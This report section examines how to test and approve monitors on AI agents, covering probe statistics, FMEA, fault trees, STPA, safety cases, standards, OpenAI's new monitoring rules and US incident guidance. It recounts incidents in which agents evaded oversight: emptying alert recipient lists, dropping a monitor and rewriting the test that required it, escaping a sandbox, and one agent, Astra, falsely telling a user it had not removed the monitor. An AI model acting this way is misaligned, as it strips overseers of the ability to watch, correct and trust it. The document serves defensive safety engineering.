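Two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 show how such tests can fail. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes the first, in which a researcher asked an agent to build evaluation tasks from feedback on the company's Slack without posting anything there. When the monitor on this work stalled, the agent first decided that the ban on posting did not cover automatic safety alerts, but later reversed that decision. Its helper emptied the lists of alert recipients, and the monitor kept recording findings that nobody received.

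A heartbeat and reconciliation would both have looked normal throughout, because the monitor was still checking everything. Only a probe that had to reach a person would have failed.

In the second incident, a user asked an agent based on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a reference program without changing the existing tools. Another agent had told Astra never to disable the monitor. Astra passed the job to a helper but loosened the instruction, telling it to monitor "as appropriate" to the reference code, and both agents took this as permission to drop the monitor. They also replaced the test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. When the user asked Astra whether it had removed the monitor, Astra said it had not.

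After that change, the test would have failed if an engineer had restored the monitor. The test was ordinary code that the agent could edit, which is convenient for software development but wrong for a proof test. The company in the running example should keep its probes, and the rule for passing them, out of the agent's reach, like the monitors' settings. It should also get an alert when a probe stops running, because deleting a test is easier than reversing it.

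Neither run stopped automatically. OpenAI rated both incidents below its highest severity level, the only one at which the security team is paged immediately. The company has since instructed the model reviewing its agents' actions to block attempts to disable monitoring. OpenAI still has no satisfying explanation for the agents' behaviour.

### How many probes are enough

One probe can find a broken connection, but estimating how often a monitor misses dangerous commands takes many. If a monitor misses a share p of dangerous commands, the chance that it catches n independent probes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives n ≈ 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 20 is nearly 3. Therefore, if a monitor catches all n probes, its miss rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

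| Miss rate to rule out | Probes needed with no miss | Probes needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 47 |
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |

A test that allows no misses often rejects good monitors. A monitor that misses 5 per cent of commands, half the permitted 10 per cent, has only a 21 per cent chance of catching 30 probes in a row. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would need a miss rate of about 0.35 per cent. To avoid rejecting good monitors, a developer has to send more probes and allow a few misses.

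Claims about two monitors together need much more testing than claims about each one. Suppose the classifier and the reviewing model each catch 300 probes without a miss, which supports a miss rate below 1 per cent for each. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same command less than once in 10,000. But the 300 probes can't establish that joint rate. Supporting it directly takes 30,000 probes with no joint miss, a hundred times as many.

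The company can reduce the cost by sending the second monitor, perhaps a large model or a person, only the probes that the first one missed. If the first misses about 1 per cent, the test still uses 30,000 probes, but the second monitor checks only about 300 and has to catch them all.

These numbers hold only if the probes are a random sample of the dangers the monitor will meet. Three hundred rewordings of one command are closer to one probe than to 300, and an attacker will not choose attacks at random. Past failures are a better source of probes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after an internal trial and turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that agents may behave differently during evaluation. This affects tests that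 wait for the agent to misbehave more than it affects probes, which an engineer can send without relying on the agent.

### Three analyses of one bypass

Tests measure how well the protection works now. Before a bypass, engineers also need to predict what could go wrong. They have several methods for this, and each misses different kinds of problems.

Suppose any one of the three monitors on the server agent can hold a command. At 2 p.m. an engineer takes the reviewing model out of service for an update and makes the agent's account read-only to compensate. At 5 p.m. the engineer puts the new model into service and lifts the restriction.

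Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which the reactor operators had used, goes through the components one at a time. For this bypass, part of it might look like this:

| Component | Failure | Effect | How anyone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Stops responding | Only the rule checker is left | The heartbeat stops |
| Read-only setting | Does not apply to helpers that the agent starts | Helpers can still delete data | A probe sent from a helper |
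| Alert software | Its list of recipients is empty | A monitor holds the command but nobody comes | A probe that has to reach a person |
| Reviewing model | Comes back without its connection | The agent has full permissions and one monitor fewer | A probe or reconciliation |

FMEA is good at finding simple faults in mundane parts, such as the list of recipients. An analysis that started from "a dangerous command runs" could easily leave that list out, because the command does not run in this row. But FMEA considers one failure at a time, so it is bad at finding combinations of failures.

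A fault tree works in the other direction, from an unwanted event back to its possible causes. The analyst joins the causes with AND where all are necessary and OR where any one is enough. For the agent to delete customer data during the update, the read-only setting has to fail AND the classifier has to miss the command AND the rule checker has to miss it. With an illustrative failure rate of 1 per cent for the setting and the earlier miss rates of 10 per cent for the classifier and 70 per cent for the rule checker, the probability for each dangerous command is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.07 per cent.

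The agent could also send passwords outside the company. A read-only account can still open a password file and then request a web page with the password in its address. The read-only restriction doesn't prevent this, so this branch of the tree has one fewer cause and the probability is 0.1 × 0.7, or 7 per cent, a hundred times higher. The company should also block the agent's network access during the update.

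Fault trees can also include shared causes. If one configuration file controls the read-only setting and both remaining monitors, and there is a 0.5 per cent chance that the engineer breaks it during the update, the probability of deletion rises from 0.07 to 0.57 per cent. An FMEA might list the file as one more component without anyone calculating how much it matters. However, a fault tree covers only the events that somebody chose to analyse, and it represents timing poorly.

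System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the work of Nancy Leveson, who also ran the N-version experiment with Knight. It treats an accident as a loss of control, which can happen even when every component works. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and draws who controls what, and through which commands and feedback. For each command, the analyst then asks whether it could cause harm if somebody

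- fails to give it,
- gives it in the wrong situation,
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or
- stops it too soon or keeps it going too long.

Last, the analyst looks for reasons why a sensible person or program would do so.

The command to make the account read-only can cause problems even when the software does what its designers intended. If the engineer gives the command after taking the reviewing model out, the agent has full permissions and one fewer monitor for a few minutes. If the command arrives while the agent is moving a database, the move stops halfway. If the restriction lasts too long, fault reports pile up, and a colleague may lend the agent another account to clear them. The engineer can also easily lift the restriction too early, because the update can report success while the new model is still loading.

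The drawing may also show a loop that a list of components would not show. This agent maintains the company's servers, and the monitors run on those servers, so the agent could install the update to its own monitor unless somebody prevents it.

STPA gives no probabilities, so it would not have shown that the password route matters a hundred times more than deletion. It also tends to produce many scenarios, and the team has to decide which ones to pursue. For a bypass the company repeats every month, it seems reasonable to use all three methods once and keep the results. For a one-off bypass, a fault tree of the worst events and the STPA questions about timing would probably find the most problems for the effort.

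### What approval rests on

In several industries, the decision about whether the tests and analyses are good enough rests on a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

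A safety case for the three-hour update would start with the claim that the agent is acceptably safe while the reviewing model is out of service. Narrower claims would support it, each with evidence. The agent cannot write to any database, as a probe from each route confirmed at five past two. It cannot reach the internet. The two remaining monitors passed their tests that morning. The bypass ends at five, and the agent stays restricted until a probe shows that the new model can hold a command.

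The main objection to safety cases is that people write them to justify decisions they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. Anthropic's February risk rating had a similar weakness, since it overlooked the feedback contractors. A safety case is reliable only if people have searched thoroughly for evidence against it, so a reviewer who didn't write it should do some of the searching.

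Standards give approvers limited help with AI monitors. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is a technical report on functional safety and AI, so it informs engineers but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes: Class I can meet existing functional safety standards; Class II can't fully meet them, but engineers can identify other methods that give the necessary properties; and Class III has no known set of such methods. The company's rule checker is ordinary software that engineers could develop under existing standards. The reviewing model looks much more like Class III, which is a reason not to rely on it as the only protection while another protection is bypassed.

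The same bodies have been preparing TS 22440 to turn this guidance into requirements, with separate parts for the requirements, guidance and examples. It was still in draft in 2025.

UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, first published in 2020, requires the developer to make a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the product is safe. The case must cover a long list of topics, including maintenance, but the standard does not prescribe a design or a pass mark. The developer must also track indicators after release that would show whether the argument's assumptions are failing. An independent assessor checks the case. ASTM F3269, the aircraft standard for run-time assurance, is more specific about the architecture but covers far fewer systems.

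In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Providers may use technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, to achieve robustness, but the article does not require it. It also sets no number of channels, test interval or time limit for a bypass. The article does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws.

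Being powerful does not by itself make a general chatbot a high-risk system, but the Act places separate duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet these duties and a Californian law. The framework covers models that the company has released and, in some cases, internal use, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI's agents removed their monitors during internal use.

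### What OpenAI has proposed

OpenAI has published more rules about monitoring since the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its monitoring had not previously covered all training runs and other workloads that used tools. The new system increases the computing needed for the work it monitors by roughly 20 per cent. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages three teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

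Doubt therefore leads to a pause, which is the right default, but the pause may take an hour to begin. That is soon enough to interrupt an attack that takes days, but too late to stop a single command to delete a database. For that, the company in the running example needs a monitor that can hold the command before it runs.

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the records of the Hugging Face attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. By the logic of the rule of three, catching one test attack rules out only a miss rate above 95 per cent, and OpenAI already knew about this attack when it built the system. A live case in September is better evidence.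 A model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured service, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

By late October this monitoring covered every training run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, as well as internal coding traffic. For somewhat weaker models, it covered "most workloads", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The remaining exposure depends on what share of harmful attempts occurs in the unmonitored workloads, which nobody outside OpenAI can estimate.

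On 29 September OpenAI published "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training", which covers reinforcement learning, the stage where a model learns from rewards for completed tasks. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, its recommendations include a live monitor set to catch as much as possible, alerts that page a person and automatically pause the run, and storage that prevents anyone from overwriting transcripts. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The proposal does not cover the use of finished models, inside or outside the company. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted whether the proposal would be enough but thought it would be far better than current practice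 if OpenAI implemented all of it.

OpenAI's plan after the October incidents goes further. Help Net Security reports that each type of workload will need its own safety case for how it is monitored, and that OpenAI's systems will shut down any workload without one. This addresses a gap the company had found, where a monitored agent could start an unmonitored workload. If the rule works, unmonitored workloads will stop by default, without anyone having to look for them.

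It also creates two new problems. Automatic termination can do harm, so the case for each workload should include a safe way to stop. Every other component also comes to depend on the software that decides whether a workload has a valid case. If agents can edit that software or write the cases themselves, the plan only moves the original problem to another part of the system.

OpenAI's "Control Room" can stop a research workload from producing more output within 35 seconds, according to the Chinese news report IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams do not each have to provide their own off switch.

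On 30 November OpenAI proposed making such evidence a condition for building more powerful models across the industry. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI suggested basing common benchmarks on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity may help to set the threshold, but it doesn't measure how well a monitor works, so that evidence would still have to come from tests like those described above.

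### The October 2026 guidance

On 16 October 2026 the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. "Super intelligence" here means AI, because a recent executive order told federal agencies to use the new term, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. In a March report on monitoring AI systems after release, NIST (2026) had already recorded repeated calls for more guidance on methods.

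The ten practices are voluntary. The lawyers who wrote National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* nevertheless expect them to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. Several practices bear directly on monitors:

- Developers should make sure that agents cannot reach the monitors or their logs, and should attack their own monitors to find weaknesses. They should assume that the text a monitor reads may contain an attack on the monitor.
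- They should place canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something outside its limits.
- After an incident, they should check the facts with people and with models from a different family, which is a use of diversity.
- They should have a policy for shutting agents down when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

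This table compares the guidance and OpenAI's rules with what plants require of a maintenance bypass.

| Plant rule | OpenAI's rules and plans | October guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 30 minutes to clear a critical alert; none reported for a monitor that is off | None reported, but a policy for shutdown when a monitor fails |
| Visibility | Alerts that page staff; transcripts that nobody can overwrite | Tamper-resistant logs that agents cannot reach |
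| Compensating measure | Isolation and other layers, strictest for Astra and cyber work | Limited access and canaries; no specific substitute for a missing monitor reported |
| Restoration | After the July attack, workloads resumed one at a time | Test of monitors, logs and shutdown before restart; replay of the incident; written record of the remaining risk |

The guidance is strongest on restoration. A developer has to confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work before restarting an agent. The Buncefield depot and Anthropic's feedback platforms both lacked an effective check of this kind. Replaying the incident is a useful extra test, but a slightly altered version would be a harder and more informative test.

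Operators of AI agents can see less about the status of their monitors than operators in a reactor's control room can about their protections. Logs and alerts record what the monitors detect, whereas the display that the NRC recommends shows which protection is currently out of service. An operator of AI agents could build the same display from heartbeats and reconciliation.

The largest gap is the lack of time limits on bypasses. A policy of shutting down when a monitor fails covers unplanned outages, but a declared bypass is not a failure and might never trigger a shutdown. This matters because the agents the guidance is particularly meant for are already in bypass when it begins to apply to them. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA described the guidance as meant particularly for unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards".

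Senior leaders must be satisfied with the risk before a run starts or resumes, which is stricter than requiring a supervisor's signature on a permit. But National Law Review notes that one assessment can cover several runs. Although this saves work when the runs are alike, the assessment may be out of date if a later run uses a more capable model, as the refinery's estimate of how often its heater would trip was.
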